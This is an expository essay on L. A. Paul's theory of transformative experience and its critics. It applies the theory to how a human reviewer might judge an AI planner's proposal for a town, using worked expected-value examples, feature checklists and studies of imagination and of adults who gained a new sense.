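# Transformative experience and judging AI-proposed futures whose value cannot be known in advance

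## Transformative choices and the reviewer's task

A transformative experience teaches a person something she could not have learned without living through it, and also changes what she cares about. The philosopher L. A. Paul gave the idea its current form in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, where her main example is having a first child. Other candidates are emigration, war, religious conversion, and gaining or losing a sense. Paul argued that when one of the futures open to a person is transformative, the way people usually suppose a sensible adult makes a big decision fails. That method is to imagine each future, judge how good it would be, and take the best.

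The difficulty also arises outside private life. A person who must approve or reject an AI system's plan may have to judge a way of life that nobody has lived yet and that would change the people who lived it.

### Two kinds of change

An experience is epistemically transformative when it teaches a person what it is like to have it, and she could not have learned that any other way. The usual illustration is Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every scientific fact about colour and the human eye. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson meant the case as an argument against physicalism, the view that the physical facts are all the facts. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) sets that dispute aside and focuses on what Mary cannot know before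 she leaves the room. Paul's Mary knows slightly less than Jackson's, because she does not know whether red will delight or frighten her, or how strongly. Even if someone told her, correctly, that she would feel joy, she would not know what it is like to feel joy while seeing red.

An ordinary person can be in Mary's position when choosing breakfast. In *The Transformative Experience*, a talk for the website Edge, Paul (2014) imagined a traveller in Thailand who can order ripe pineapple, which she knows and likes, or durian, which she has never tasted. Some people call durian the king of fruits, and others compare it to eating vanilla ice cream next to a sewer. The traveller will not know which fruit she would prefer, however many of these descriptions she collects. The choice matters little, so she can flip a coin, or order the durian because she likes trying new things.

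An experience is personally transformative when it changes a person's core preferences, her goals or her sense of who she is. Tasting durian does not do this, but becoming a parent often does. Paul thinks parenthood is also epistemically transformative, because nobody has seen and held her own newborn before her first child arrives, and babysitting a niece is too different to show her what that is like. Several philosophers disagree, and think people can work out a good deal of what parenthood is like from similar experiences. Paul allows that some parents keep their old priorities. But a person cannot tell in advance whether she will, because how much parenthood changes her depends on what it is like for her.

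Paul's most extreme case is a fictional one from *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), the opening chapter of her book. A person has one chance to become a vampire, with no way back. All her friends have already accepted, and they tell her that life now has a new meaning, though they cannot explain it to a human. Their enthusiasm is some evidence, but it reflects the preferences they have as vampires. *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019) adds that the bite itself might have twisted what they want.

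A transformative choice has at least one option that would bring an experience of both kinds. Paul also stresses that these choices are usually irreversible in practice. Someone can leave the army or move back home, but she cannot undo the experience of having gone.

### Expected value

Paul's standard of rational choice comes from decision theory, the formal study of how to choose under uncertainty. A person lists the possible outcomes of each option, gives every outcome a value and a probability, multiplies the two, and adds up the products. The sum is the option's expected value, and the rational choice is the option with the highest sum. In symbols, the value of an act A is

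V(A) = Σ p(S) × U(A, S)

where S ranges over the ways the world might be, p(S) is the probability of each, and U(A, S) is how good things would be for the person if she did A and the world were that way.

Richard Pettigrew (2014), in *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I*, describes someone who may enter a room where he will either receive £5 or lose £5. If he stays outside, nothing happens. Suppose he thinks the two results equally likely and values each pound equally. Entering is then worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0, the same as staying out, so he may do either. If he has reason to put the chance of winning at 60%, entering is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−5) = 1, and he should go in.

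The traveller in Thailand, by contrast, knows the probability, since ordering durian means she will certainly taste it. She doesn't know U, the value of tasting it. Decision theorists have rules for people who lack probabilities. Maximin chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and maximax chooses the option with the best possible outcome. Paul points out that neither rule can be applied without values. A diner can use maximin to choose a plain steak over an odd-sounding fish dish because she has eaten bad fish and knows how bad it was. Listing "durian tastes disgusting" as a possible outcome wouldn't help the traveller, because she would still have to say how intense the disgust would be. Pettigrew thinks a person can get round this by assigning probabilities to the possible values.

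### Paul's argument

The ignorance and the change of values together give an argument with four premises.

1. To choose rationally, a person needs at least a rough value for each outcome of each option.
2. When the choice is about how to live, the value of an outcome depends largely on its subjective value: how good that life is for the person living it, including what it is like to live it.
3. Nobody can know what an epistemically transformative outcome is like before living it, so nobody can put a well-founded value on it beforehand.
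4. A personally transformative outcome would also change the values that the person uses to judge it, so her verdict afterwards may differ from her verdict now.

Paul concludes that a person cannot rationally make a transformative choice by asking what each option would be like for her, whether she accepts or refuses the new experience. On this view, someone who stays childless because she is sure she would hate parenthood chooses no more rationally than someone who has a child because she is sure she would love it.

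*Transformative Experience*, Daniel Villiger's (2024) survey of the debate, shows that the demand for values in premise 1 depends on a particular reading of decision theory, on which values are real mental states and the theory governs how a person deliberates as well as what she does. Many economists make neither assumption. They treat a choice as rational if it is consistent with the person's other choices, and on that test there is nothing wrong with having a child on a whim. Someone who decides to try for a baby if it rains on her birthday has chosen well, by a purely evaluative standard, provided that having the baby was in fact the better option. Whether or not this defends parents, it offers little to someone whose job is to approve plans, because she has to give reasons before the result is known. Paul's demanding reading seems to fit her better than it fits the private choosers Paul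 had in mind.

Premise 2 allows things other than subjective value to count. A couple may care about the environment, or want an heir, and can weigh those considerations without knowing what parenthood is like. Paul replies that the unknown subjective value could be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else. She grants exceptions where the stakes are low. If the Australian tourist board paid foreigners a large sum to taste Vegemite, a yeast spread that some people find revolting, a visitor could take the money without caring about the taste. For a choice as large as having a child, she thinks somebody would have to show that there is another consideration large enough to outweigh the unknown value.

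The argument depends most on premise 3, and most of the published criticism targets it. Yuri Cath's *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* splits the premise into two claims. The first is that a person can know what it is like to do something only if she has done it, and the second is that she can estimate its subjective value only if she knows what it is like. Both could be false. A person might imagine the experience well enough, or get a usable estimate of its value from other people's reports without knowing what it is like. Paul does not deny that somebody might guess correctly. Mary might predict that colour will frighten her and turn out to be right. Her prediction would still be a guess, and Paul thinks she should not base a decision on it.

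Pettigrew's restatement of the argument helps show that premise 4 raises a problem of its own. He asks the reader to imagine a man without children who knows exactly what he values now and what he would value as a father. The man now prefers spending time with his friends to spending it with a child, but as a father he would prefer the reverse. Under orthodox decision theory, he should use the values he holds when he chooses. But his later self will live with the result, and it seems odd that his later values should count for nothing. More information would not help, because he already has all of it. So a forecaster who could perfectly predict people's later reactions would deal with premise 3 but not premise 4.

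Paul considers replacing the first-person question with statistics. A would-be parent could ask whether people who have children mostly end up better off than they would have been without them. Paul calls the research mixed and found little support in it for the belief that children raise their parents' well-being, but she would object to the method even if the data were perfect. She imagines Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy but decides against having one solely because of the figures, and Anne, who expects to be miserable as a mother but has a child because, in her world, the figures favour it. Both follow the evidence but seem to leave themselves out of a decision about their own lives. Paul proposes instead that people can choose an experience for the sake of revelation, to find out what it is like and who they will become, though few of her critics accept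 this.

### What Paul took from Lewis and Ullmann-Margalit

The epistemic half of the argument goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. In *What Experience Teaches*, he held that having an experience is "the best way or perhaps the only way" to know what it is like. Amy Kind (2018) opens her discussion of Paul in *What Imagination Teaches* with this line. Lewis also used the Vegemite example before Paul did, noting that being told Vegemite tastes somewhat like Marmite does not help someone who has never tasted Marmite. Lewis was writing about the mind rather than decisions, and Paul added the idea that missing knowledge of this kind leaves the expected-value calculation incomplete.

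The Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit anticipated the personal half. She thought that decision theory, like Newtonian physics, works for things of middling size and fails at the extremes. At the small end are cases such as taking one of several identical sweets from a bowl, where a person has no reason to prefer any of them and simply picks. At the large end are decisions that would change the person who makes them, which she called "opting". Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* (1984/85), an early version of her paper, lists four features of opting. The decision is likely to transform the person's beliefs and values, it is irrevocable, she knows both of these things when she makes it, and the option she rejects stays with her afterwards as a measure of how her life has gone. Oxford University Press's *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"* (2021), a post on the publisher's blog, explains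 the resulting problem using what Ullmann-Margalit called the rationality base, the stock of beliefs and desires from which a person reasons. A person has to weigh pros and cons from that base, but a big decision would alter it.

Ullmann-Margalit also had a case that anticipates premise 4 almost exactly. In a note to the final version of *Big Decisions* (2006), she describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring once they had them. He eventually had a child, became boring in just the way he had foreseen, and was happy. He had not wanted to become someone with those desires, but once he had, he approved of himself completely. She asks whether he chose rightly, and then who is asking, who is answering, and on whose behalf, but leaves these questions open.

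Ullmann-Margalit's early paper leaves out big decisions that people make in an official role and that mainly affect others, such as a statesman's decision to go to war or a judge's decision to impose a death sentence. This restriction bears directly on reviewers. Paul's argument, too, is about what Villiger calls first-personal choices, in which the chooser is the one who will live with the result. Later writers have extended the idea to illness and medical treatment. M. J. Crockett's encyclopedia entry *Transformative Experience* (2026) brings up AI only to ask how far knowledge requires a body. The application of Paul's argument to people who review AI systems' plans is this report's own.

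### The planner and the reviewer

Some proposals for organising advanced AI give reviewers a definite role. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described an arrangement closer to a well-run organisation than to a single agent with its own goals. Some systems generate alternative plans, others criticise and compare them, people choose, and further systems carry out the chosen plan in limited steps. The computer scientist David Dalrymple had made a more formal proposal in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). In his scheme, people and machines first build an explicit model of the world and specify which outcomes are acceptable. A planning system then looks for a plan that meets those requirements, and the plan must pass a check against the model before any system executes it.

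Dalrymple went on to direct Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency opened in 2024 to develop part of this approach. Its intended applications included electricity grids and supply chains. Engineers can say beforehand what failure means for a grid, and a new control system doesn't change how bad a blackout is. An AI planner that designs a way of life and forecasts how a whole population would come to feel about it is still hypothetical, but it would involve the same separation of roles, which creates the reviewer's problem. The planner proposes a plan and forecasts the world it would produce, and the reviewer, a person, must approve or reject the plan before anyone carries it out.

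The reviewer is better off than Paul's prospective parent in that she gets a forecast, possibly a very good one. But a forecast of how people will rate their lives is the kind of impersonal evidence that Sally and Anne had, and like them, she cannot learn from it what the life itself is like. Settling the requirements in advance, as in Dalrymple's version, does not remove the problem. The people who write the requirements rely on their present values, meaning what they care about before the change, and might well write different ones with the values they have after the plan has gone ahead. A reviewer also usually decides for other people as well as for herself, which Paul's parent does only in part.

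### A town of 10,000

In a hypothetical case, a planner proposes that a town of 10,000 people adopt a shorter working week, move into shared households, and accept implants that let them sense the emotions of people nearby. The town can undo all of this during the first year, but not afterward.

Asked to rate lives from 0 to 100, the residents now give their present life 50 and the proposed one 30. The planner accepts these figures as an accurate record of present values. It forecasts that things will look different once people have settled into the new arrangements:

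| Share of residents | People | Rating of the new life, afterwards | Rating of the old life, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6,000 | 80 | 20 |
| 30% | 3,000 | 45 | 20 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 5 | 20 |

The first two groups would rate the new life above the old one, so 90% of the town would say they prefer it. The other 1,000 people would be living at 5 and could not go back.

By residents' later values, the new life has an expected value of 0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 45 + 0.1 × 5 = 62, against 20 for the old life, so the plan gains 42 points per resident. By their present values it loses 20 points, since they rate the proposed life at 30 and their current one at 50. The arithmetic works the same way as in Pettigrew's room and is just as easy, but the formula needs a value for each outcome, and residents' present and later values give different ones.

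The 3,000 people in the middle group would rate the new life at 45, below the 50 they give their lives today. They would still say they are glad of the change, because by then they would rate the old life at 20. A reviewer who looks only at the 90% figure would count them as a success. Comparing their ratings before and after would show a loss, although that comparison assumes that the present and later scales measure the same thing.

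The reviewer should also inspect the basis for the figures on both sides. Residents gave their 30 without ever having sensed a neighbour's grief through an implant, so by Paul's third premise they had little to base it on. The planner's percentages must come from a reference class, the group of people whose reports a forecaster uses to predict how someone else will fare, and it is not obvious who belongs in that group when no town has lived this way. Using the three ratings also assumes that somebody has thought of every way the new life could turn out. A year with the implant might bring a good deal of what decision theorists call awareness growth, which means coming to recognise possible outcomes one had not conceived of before.

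## Checking whether a proposed world is transformative for the people judging it

Paul's argument does not apply to every part of a plan. For example, many of the town's residents have already lived with something like a shorter working week, so a reviewer can estimate its subjective value much as she would that of a longer holiday. Her first step is to find the parts whose value she cannot estimate this way.

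### Three questions for each feature

She begins by splitting the proposal into features, each small enough that a person could have met it without the others. "Shared households" is too coarse, because it covers shared meals, shared childcare, shared money and less time alone, and somebody may know one of these well and the rest not at all. She then asks three questions of each feature:

1. Has she lived with anything like it?
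2. If not, could she build it up in imagination from experiences she has had?
3. Does the planner expect it to change people's core preferences?

If she answers no to both of the first two questions, the feature is epistemically transformative for her. If she answers yes to the third, it is personally transformative. If it is both, the decision is a transformative choice. If she knows a feature well but it would change what people care about, she is in the position of Pettigrew's childless man, who has all the information but still has two sets of values. A feature that is new to her but would leave everyone's values unchanged is closer to tasting durian for the first time, and a mistake about it often does little harm.

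She can answer the first two questions from her own life, but for the third she depends on the planner. She should ask what residents will come to care about, separately from how satisfied they will be, because satisfaction can rise when life improves by their present standards or when those standards change. She can use the town's figures as one check. Residents rate their present life 50 now and would rate it 20 later. The life they are rating is the same, so the drop must come from a change in what they care about or in how they use the scale.

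Suppose the planner now breaks its forecast down by feature, and a typical reviewer answers the first two questions for herself.

| Feature | Lived with anything like it? | Could build it up? | Changes core preferences? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter working week | Yes: part-time work, long holidays | Not needed | Little | Ordinary estimate |
| Shared households | Partly: a student house, a large family | Partly | Yes, over some years | Depends on the reviewer |
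| Implant for sensing emotions | No | No | Yes | Transformative choice |

The first row is less safe than it looks. Randell (2023) argues in *Familiar transformative experiences* that experiences of a familiar kind can still transform people, because a person's perspective and social surroundings may let her appreciate elements of them she had missed. A reviewer who once worked four days a week probably did so while her friends worked five. In the town, everyone would have the extra day off, and she has never lived among people who expect her to be free that day.

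Living in a shared household could change people gradually. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, argue that many transformations build up over long periods. A resident might never know which month she stopped wanting a home of her own, and a reviewer who asks whether each small step would change her could answer no every time. The reviewer should ask the third question about life after several years as well as about the next step.

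She should also be careful about her own sense of which preferences are core. In *Models of Transformative Decision-Making*, Zimmerman and Ullman (2020) asked people recruited online to imagine a device that could make them more intelligent but less happy, or less intelligent but happier. Of the 107 choices they report, 54 were to change nothing, 30 were to become happier and less intelligent, and 23 were to become more intelligent and less happy. Participants also rated how different from themselves each change would make them, from 0 to 100. People who chose to give up intelligence rated losing it as a smaller change to themselves than people who chose to gain intelligence did. The study doesn't show whether people play down changes they want or choose changes that already seem small to them. Either way, a reviewer who likes the plan is more likely to report that it leaves her core preferences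 alone.

After classifying the features, she needs to ask the second question again about the combination, even if she has passed each feature separately. Someone who has shared a house knows what it is like to hear a quarrel through a wall, but in the town she would also feel it through the wall, every night, with five other people in the building.

### How far imagination reaches

Almost all the philosophical dispute is about the second question, and no one involved denies that people can combine experiences they know. *Online evaluation of novel choices by simultaneous representation of multiple memories* (Barron, Dolan and Behrens, 2013) examines how the brain does this. The researchers offered people foods they had never tasted, each combining familiar ingredients, such as jelly made with tea. While participants considered the foods, the researchers scanned their brains for repetition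 suppression, the weaker response that neurons give when they have just been active. If thinking of one item weakens the response to another, the two probably draw on some of the same neurons. The scans suggested that people imagine a new food by recalling separate memories of its ingredients at the same time, in the hippocampus and medial prefrontal cortex, and that these memories are briefly linked in the process.

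After the scan, an auction measured the value each person had constructed. In this type of auction, a bidder names the most she would pay, a random price is drawn, and she buys at that price if it is no higher than her bid. She does best by bidding her true value, because her bid affects only whether she buys, not the price. The bids show that people readily put a value on something they have never had. A reviewer would most want to know how accurate her own estimates are, but the bids do not show whether the tea jelly was as good as the bidders expected. Crockett takes the study as a hint that people may build the value of a transformative option out of their current values in the same way. If so, the method would work badly for a reviewer when the plan changes those values.

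People can also reason from the category a new thing belongs to, and Zimmerman and Ullman built a model of this. Their shopper finds a yellow fruit shaped like a grape on a market stall. In the model every food has a shape, a colour and a taste, with the taste recorded as a yes or no for sweet, sour, salty, bitter and umami. Foods sit in a tree that runs from food in general to kinds such as fruit, then to grapes, then to particular grapes. Foods on the same branch tend to share shape and taste, while their colours vary more. The simulated shopper has eaten green grapes and green broccoli. From its shape the model places the yellow fruit among the grapes, infers that it probably tastes like a green one, and gives it a similar value. If nothing in the tree fits, the model can open a new branch, and it can add a bonus or a penalty for novelty itself:

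U(F) = u_taste(F) + u_new(F)

where F is the food, the first term is the value of its expected taste, and the second is how much the person likes or dislikes trying a new kind of thing. The second term captures the traveller's reason for ordering durian.

This part of their chapter is a simulation, and Zimmerman and Ullman chose the settings that make taste follow shape. It shows that a layman's guess about a grape can be reasonable if his knowledge of food is well organised. A reviewer's knowledge of ways of life may not be as well organised, and she cannot be sure which visible traits go with the ones she cares about. Zimmerman and Ullman also acknowledge that their model would struggle to find relevant experiences to draw on for a decision such as trading a current sense for a new one.

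The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on transformative experience describes several critics of Paul who argue similarly about parenthood. Elizabeth Harman thinks that people who helped to raise a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, have at least some evidence of what parenthood is like. Meena Krishnamurthy thinks that similar experiences, even looking after a cat, teach a person something about what it is like to have a child. Nathaniel Sharadin starts from the parts of parenthood that are not feelings, such as too little sleep and too little money. A graduate student knows how those feel and can use that knowledge to work out part of what being a parent would be like.

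Paul answered Harman that if she had learned enough from similar experiences, becoming a parent was not transformative for her, because the transformation had happened earlier. This reply can seem to make the theory impossible to refute, since any case in which somebody foresees what an experience is like no longer counts as transformative. It does weaken Paul's claim about parenthood, which now holds for some people and not others. But the concession is useful to a reviewer because it implies that no feature is transformative in general, so each member of a panel has to answer for herself. A town could put people who grew up in large communal households on its panel, and some of them could judge that feature from experience, but it could not find anyone who had lived with the implant.

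Beyond disputing the examples, Kind thinks that imagining parenthood differs only in degree from imagining a first evening of babysitting, so a good enough imaginer could work up from one to the other. She calls this technique scaffolding, and her evidence is skilled imaginers, who she thinks can sometimes imagine experiences radically unlike any they have had. *Learning to Imagine* (Kind 2022) takes up the idea that imagining is a skill, which would mean that people differ in it and can get better. A town would then have a reason to choose or train its reviewers for this skill. But a person who has scaffolded successfully and one who has imagined something vivid and wrong may feel equally sure, and only the experience itself could show which of them was right.

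Nomy Arpaly's *What is It Like to Have a Crappy Imagination* attributes the trouble simply to poor imagination. Arpaly argues that people imagine other lives and their own future selves badly, and that they trust the result even against good evidence. Often they overlook an ordinary detail. Most people have never considered that coffee would be cold before it reached a giraffe's stomach, for example, though they could work it out. The misplaced trust does more harm, as when a depressed person's family refuses to believe what she tells them because they cannot picture it.

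Kind and Arpaly both deny that any special kind of knowledge is out of reach before the experience, but their views suggest nearly opposite advice for a reviewer. Kind encourages her to try harder to answer the second question, while Arpaly gives her reason to doubt her answer, especially if it comes easily. On the evidence here, Arpaly's warning seems more useful at this step, because a reviewer who wrongly thinks she can imagine a feature will stop checking, whereas the opposite mistake will mostly waste time.

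### Measuring what old knowledge is worth

If the line between a new combination and a new kind of experience is real, it should have some measurable effect. Ongchoco, Davis and colleagues, including Paul, propose one in *When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge* (2024). When a new experience is epistemically transformative, they say, an agent's earlier learning should be little or no help in learning to cope afterwards.

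They tested this on simulated agents inspired by *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's novel about a two-dimensional world. An agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid that contains one of four rectangular objects, and it has to work out which. From within the plane it sees only whether something blocks each of five lines of sight, so it has to walk around the object. Each move loses 0.1 points, a correct answer earns 2,000 and a wrong one loses 1,000. Once the agent has learned a good strategy, the researchers change its world. Some agents get a third dimension and can jump up to look down on the object, while others get a larger flat grid of 12 by 12.

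To measure what the old strategy is worth, the researchers compare each agent with a twin whose strategy they have scrambled at random. The twin starts with the same amount of information, all of it useless. They use computing time as a stand-in for learning, and averaged 1,000 runs for each case:

| New world | Agent with its old strategy | Scrambled twin |
|---|---|---|
| Third dimension | 6.70 seconds | 6.78 seconds |
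| Larger flat grid | 8.35 seconds | 73.05 seconds |

The old strategy cut learning time by almost nine-tenths in the larger grid but made no reliable difference in three dimensions, where an agent can look down from above and needs hardly any strategy. Task size doesn't explain the difference, since both agents learned the three-dimensional world faster than the larger grid.

Ongchoco and colleagues also asked people to imagine themselves as a circle in Flatland and to compare the two new worlds with a slider. On average, participants rated the three-dimensional world as harder to imagine and to describe to friends at home, and said it would change their behaviour more. The difference was smallest for imagining, the judgement closest to Paul's claim.

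The results make the second question more exact. A reviewer can ask how much of what she knows about getting through a day would still help her, rather than whether a feature sounds strange. She should expect an answer in degrees, as the researchers do. They do not offer the measure as a definition, and they tested only two changes, both sudden, in a simulated world they designed. Their measure also does not fully match her task. In the simulation, knowledge means a strategy for reaching a goal, and the researchers fix the rewards from outside, so the agent never has to find out whether it likes looking down from above. A reviewer could know how people would use an implant without knowing whether living with it would be good.

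### Adults who gained a sense

The critics' arguments are weakest when the experience is gaining a new sense. According to the Stanford entry, this is true of both their strategies, the appeal to similar experiences and the appeal to better imagination, because a person who has always been blind seems to have nothing similar to start from. Some adults have actually gained a new sense.

The best-known case is Sidney Bradford, an English cobbler who lost his sight at ten months old and regained it through corneal grafts at 52. The psychologists Richard Gregory and Jean Wallace began studying him within weeks of the first operation and published their account in 1963. Before the operation, Bradford had longed to see, and he used to try to picture the shape of his brother-in-law's car while washing it.

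Some of what he knew carried over to sight at once. He could read capital letters by eye because he had learned them by touch at school, and tell the time from a wall clock because he had spent years feeling the hands of his watch. But some of his expectations were wrong. He had expected a quarter moon to look like a quarter of a cake, and was surprised by the crescent. He thought he could lower himself by his hands from a high hospital window and touch the ground. He had crossed busy roads confidently when he was blind, but now the traffic frightened him.

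He had least foreseen how he would feel about seeing. He found the world drab, and flaking paint and other small blemishes upset him. In the evenings he sometimes sat without turning on the light. He became depressed and died in 1960, less than two years after the first graft. Gregory thought that part of the cause was social, because people had admired Bradford for managing remarkably well as a blind man, and he managed badly once he could see.

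Other people's accounts differ. Michael May, an American businessman, lost his sight in an accident at the age of three and regained some vision in one eye in 2000. Ione Fine and colleagues, who tested him for several years, found that he saw colour and movement well but had great trouble with faces and solid objects. Two years on he said he had become better at guessing what he saw, but that he was "still guessing". He did not sink into Bradford's misery. Joanne Milne, an Englishwoman deaf from birth, received cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve directly, at about the age of forty. In a film of the day in 2014 when an audiologist switched them on, she weeps as she hears the days of the week read out. The film covers only her first minutes of sound, though, and a reviewer would want to know what she thought after some years. (Parents who choose an implant for a deaf child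 face a further problem, because they decide for someone else.)

These are a few cases, and people who become the subject of books or films are unlikely to be typical. They count against a strong version of Paul's third premise, on which a person could know nothing useful in advance, because Bradford had already learned by touch to read a clock face. They count at least as much against the hope that imagination will settle the matter. Bradford had spent years picturing shapes, and he got some of them right but was mistaken about whether seeing them would make him happy. A reviewer of the proposed town might correctly predict that the implant would warn her of a neighbour's anger before he spoke, but she would have much less to go on in predicting whether she would be glad to know. She is also worse placed than Bradford, who could at least question sighted people.

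### How descriptions mislead

At this stage a reviewer has only a description of the proposed world, and how it is written can decide her answers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides visions of a very good future into concrete and sublime ones. Concrete visions describe daily life in detail, and he complains that they come out too small and too familiar, like the present with its problems removed and some favourite pleasures added. He borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's image of great apes who wonder whether to evolve into humans and list plentiful bananas among the benefits. Humans do have plenty of bananas, but the apes have missed nearly everything that being human involves.

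Sublime visions avoid this by stressing how far the future would exceed anything we know, but they lose content as a result. Someone who hears that a life would be wonderful in ways she cannot grasp has nothing to test against her own experience. Carlsmith prefers to start from the best moments people have had and extrapolate in the same direction. That keeps some content, but it relies on the kind of scaling up that Kind defends and Bradford's disappointment calls into question.

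In the town's case, a planner that described the implant as "like having a very perceptive friend" would be giving the reviewer the banana version. She knows what a perceptive friend is like, so she might answer yes to the first question. If the planner described it as "a new depth of human connection," she couldn't answer any of the three.

A detailed description can also make a world sound worse than it would be. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, tested written utopias on several hundred people and reports in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* that none of the utopias averaged as much as 4 on a 5-point scale. He thinks such descriptions sound dull because they leave out conflict, homogeneous because they show everyone living in one way, and alien because they depart too far from what readers know. A vision that stressed individual freedom scored best, but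 he points out that abstract visions of that kind are hard to picture.

*Visualizing Utopia* reports that no complete utopia in Karnofsky's survey reached 4, but single properties such as "no one goes hungry" scored 4.5 or higher. If a proposal is split into features, a planner could therefore win approval for every part of a world that reviewers would reject as a whole. The comparison is not quite fair, because the high-scoring properties he lists remove plain evils, and few people would object to that. The gap is still a good reason for reviewers to judge the assembled plan as well as its parts.

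Karnofsky is more hopeful because change happens gradually in practice. He says much about the present would horrify someone from 300 years ago, but a person who lived through those years one step at a time might feel all right about it. That may be true, but a reviewer still wouldn't know which reaction to trust. The person who gets used to each step may be learning that her fears were groundless, or her values may be shifting a little each time, as Carel and Kidd's work would suggest.

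### Signs of a wrong classification

A reviewer has probably passed a feature as familiar too quickly if her case for it rests on a shared name. Having lived in a shared house, for example, is a poor basis if she could leave at the end of term and the town's residents can't leave after the first year. It helps to ask her for three differences between the new version and the one she knew. If she can't name any, she has more likely overlooked them than found a perfect match. She should also be suspicious if people who have lived with the nearest equivalent describe it very differently from one another, or if the planner forecasts reactions far from what her own experience suggests. When a feature is familiar and doesn't change values, her estimate and a good forecast should be fairly close.

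The opposite mistake is to call something transformative because the description sounded odd. One sign of this is that a judge's objection fades when somebody describes the same arrangement in plain words or introduces it a step at a time. Another is that she learns nothing new from a short trial. If her view after a fortnight in a shared household matches the one she wrote down beforehand, she could imagine that much of it after all, though she can't learn much about the tenth year from a fortnight. She may also find that she calls a change deep mainly because she dislikes it, as the participants in Zimmerman and Ullman's study perhaps did with the loss of intelligence.

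The town could also test how well its reviewers predict their own reactions to something unfamiliar. Before the trial fortnight in a shared house, each reviewer predicts how she will rate it from 0 to 100, and at the end she gives her actual rating. Suppose the predictions are off by 25 points on average. In the full proposal, residents rate the new life only 20 points below the old one by their present values. If reviewers' predictions are off by more than that for a single fortnight, a 20-point gap is a weak reason to reject a plan that also includes the implant, and their predictions would be no better a reason to approve it.

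## Estimating the value of a life one cannot imagine

A reviewer who cannot predict her own reaction to a fortnight in a shared house can still judge the plan. Few people know what torture or a year in solitary confinement is like, yet people readily call both terrible. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, build the main reply to Paul on cases like these. They agree that a person cannot know in advance what an epistemically transformative experience is like, but deny that she has to know this to estimate how good it would be for her. The claim they deny is the second of the two that Cath found inside Paul's third premise.

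### Value without acquaintance

Dougherty and colleagues' clearest example is a fairground attraction called the Mystery Closet. Mary, still in her black-and-white room, reads on a flyer that visitors to the closet have an experience so rare that almost none of them can have had it before. Entry is free, and the thousands who have gone in all say they greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but she has excellent evidence that she would be glad she went. Paul accepted this in discussion with them, but she doubts that it carries over to experiences that people value very differently, such as parenthood. They reply that when people who have had an experience disagree about its value, that value is harder to estimate, whether or not the experience is new.

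People can also learn about value by watching. A dog that bounds along a beach, wags its tail and chases gulls is plainly enjoying itself, though no human knows what it is like to be that dog. Dougherty and colleagues also think, as Harman does, that a rough resemblance to past experience can be enough to estimate the value of a new one.

Dougherty and colleagues think Paul's examples seem persuasive because they combine two kinds of ignorance. A person may not know what an experience is like, or she may not know which of several experiences she will have. Mary wonders whether red will delight or frighten her, and the would-be vampire wonders whether chicken blood will disgust her. Most of the worry in both cases is about which reaction they will have, and decision theory is designed to handle that kind of uncertainty. A walker under a grey sky has the same kind of uncertainty about whether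 she will get wet, although she knows exactly what getting wet and staying dry are like.

They add that Paul's original argument, if it worked, would apply to far more decisions than she intended. A first date has some small chance of leading to parenthood, so anyone unable to put a value on parenthood could not work out the expected value of going on the date. Paul has since limited her claim to high-stakes decisions, which excludes the date but still covers the town.

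Someone might still object that the subjective value of a life is more than how much a person would like it. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, asks what more it could be. He imagines a man who learns from a crystal ball exactly how happy fatherhood would make him, how it would affect his career and how happy the child would be. If the man says he still cannot assess fatherhood because he does not know the exact texture of the experience, Bykvist calls him a "texture fetishist", a figure also discussed in Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017). Bykvist thinks such people are rare and that rationality does not require anyone to become one.

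He reaches the same conclusion on two accounts of subjective value. If a life's value depends on how the person responds to it, she needs to know only that she will like how it feels, which she can know without knowing how it feels. If some combination of feelings makes a life good regardless of how she responds, she is like someone buying wine she cannot taste first. She can ask connoisseurs who know her palate and, when they disagree, give more credence to the ones she trusts more.

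This seems right for the cases it covers, and a reviewer does not need to know exactly what the implant would feel like. But Bykvist sets aside cases in which core preferences change, so the argument does not answer Paul's fourth premise.

### Probabilities over one's own future rating

Pettigrew shows how to turn such evidence into a decision. In *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I*, he distinguishes two ways a taste can be new. Vegemite may resemble something the taster has eaten before, although she does not know what. She can then list the foods it might resemble, whose values she knows, and give each a probability. Or Vegemite may resemble nothing she has eaten, in which case she cannot make this list.

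His way round the second case is to list values instead of experiences:

V(A) = Σ u × p(my utility for A is u)

where A is the act, u runs over every value the act might turn out to have for her, and p is how probable she thinks each one is. The formula does not ask what the experience is like. It treats her own later valuation as an unknown fact about the world, like tomorrow's weather. Utilities are numbers, so she knows the full range of possible answers even when she cannot describe the experiences behind them. She can usually narrow the range too. However bad Vegemite tastes, it will be better than severe pain, and however good, it will not match seeing someone she loves happy.

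The planner's forecast for the town is already in this form. Its expected value is 62, which is 12 points higher than the 50 that residents give their present life. (Using the 20 they would later give their old life would widen the gap, but which scale to use is a separate dispute.) The reviewer can then ask how wrong the forecast would have to be to change her verdict. Each percentage point of probability she moves from the best outcome to the worst lowers the expected value by 0.75.

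| Chance of 80 | Chance of 45 | Chance of 5 | Expected value | Against 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 62 | Plan wins |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 54.5 | Plan wins |
| 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 50 | Tie |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 47 | Present life wins |

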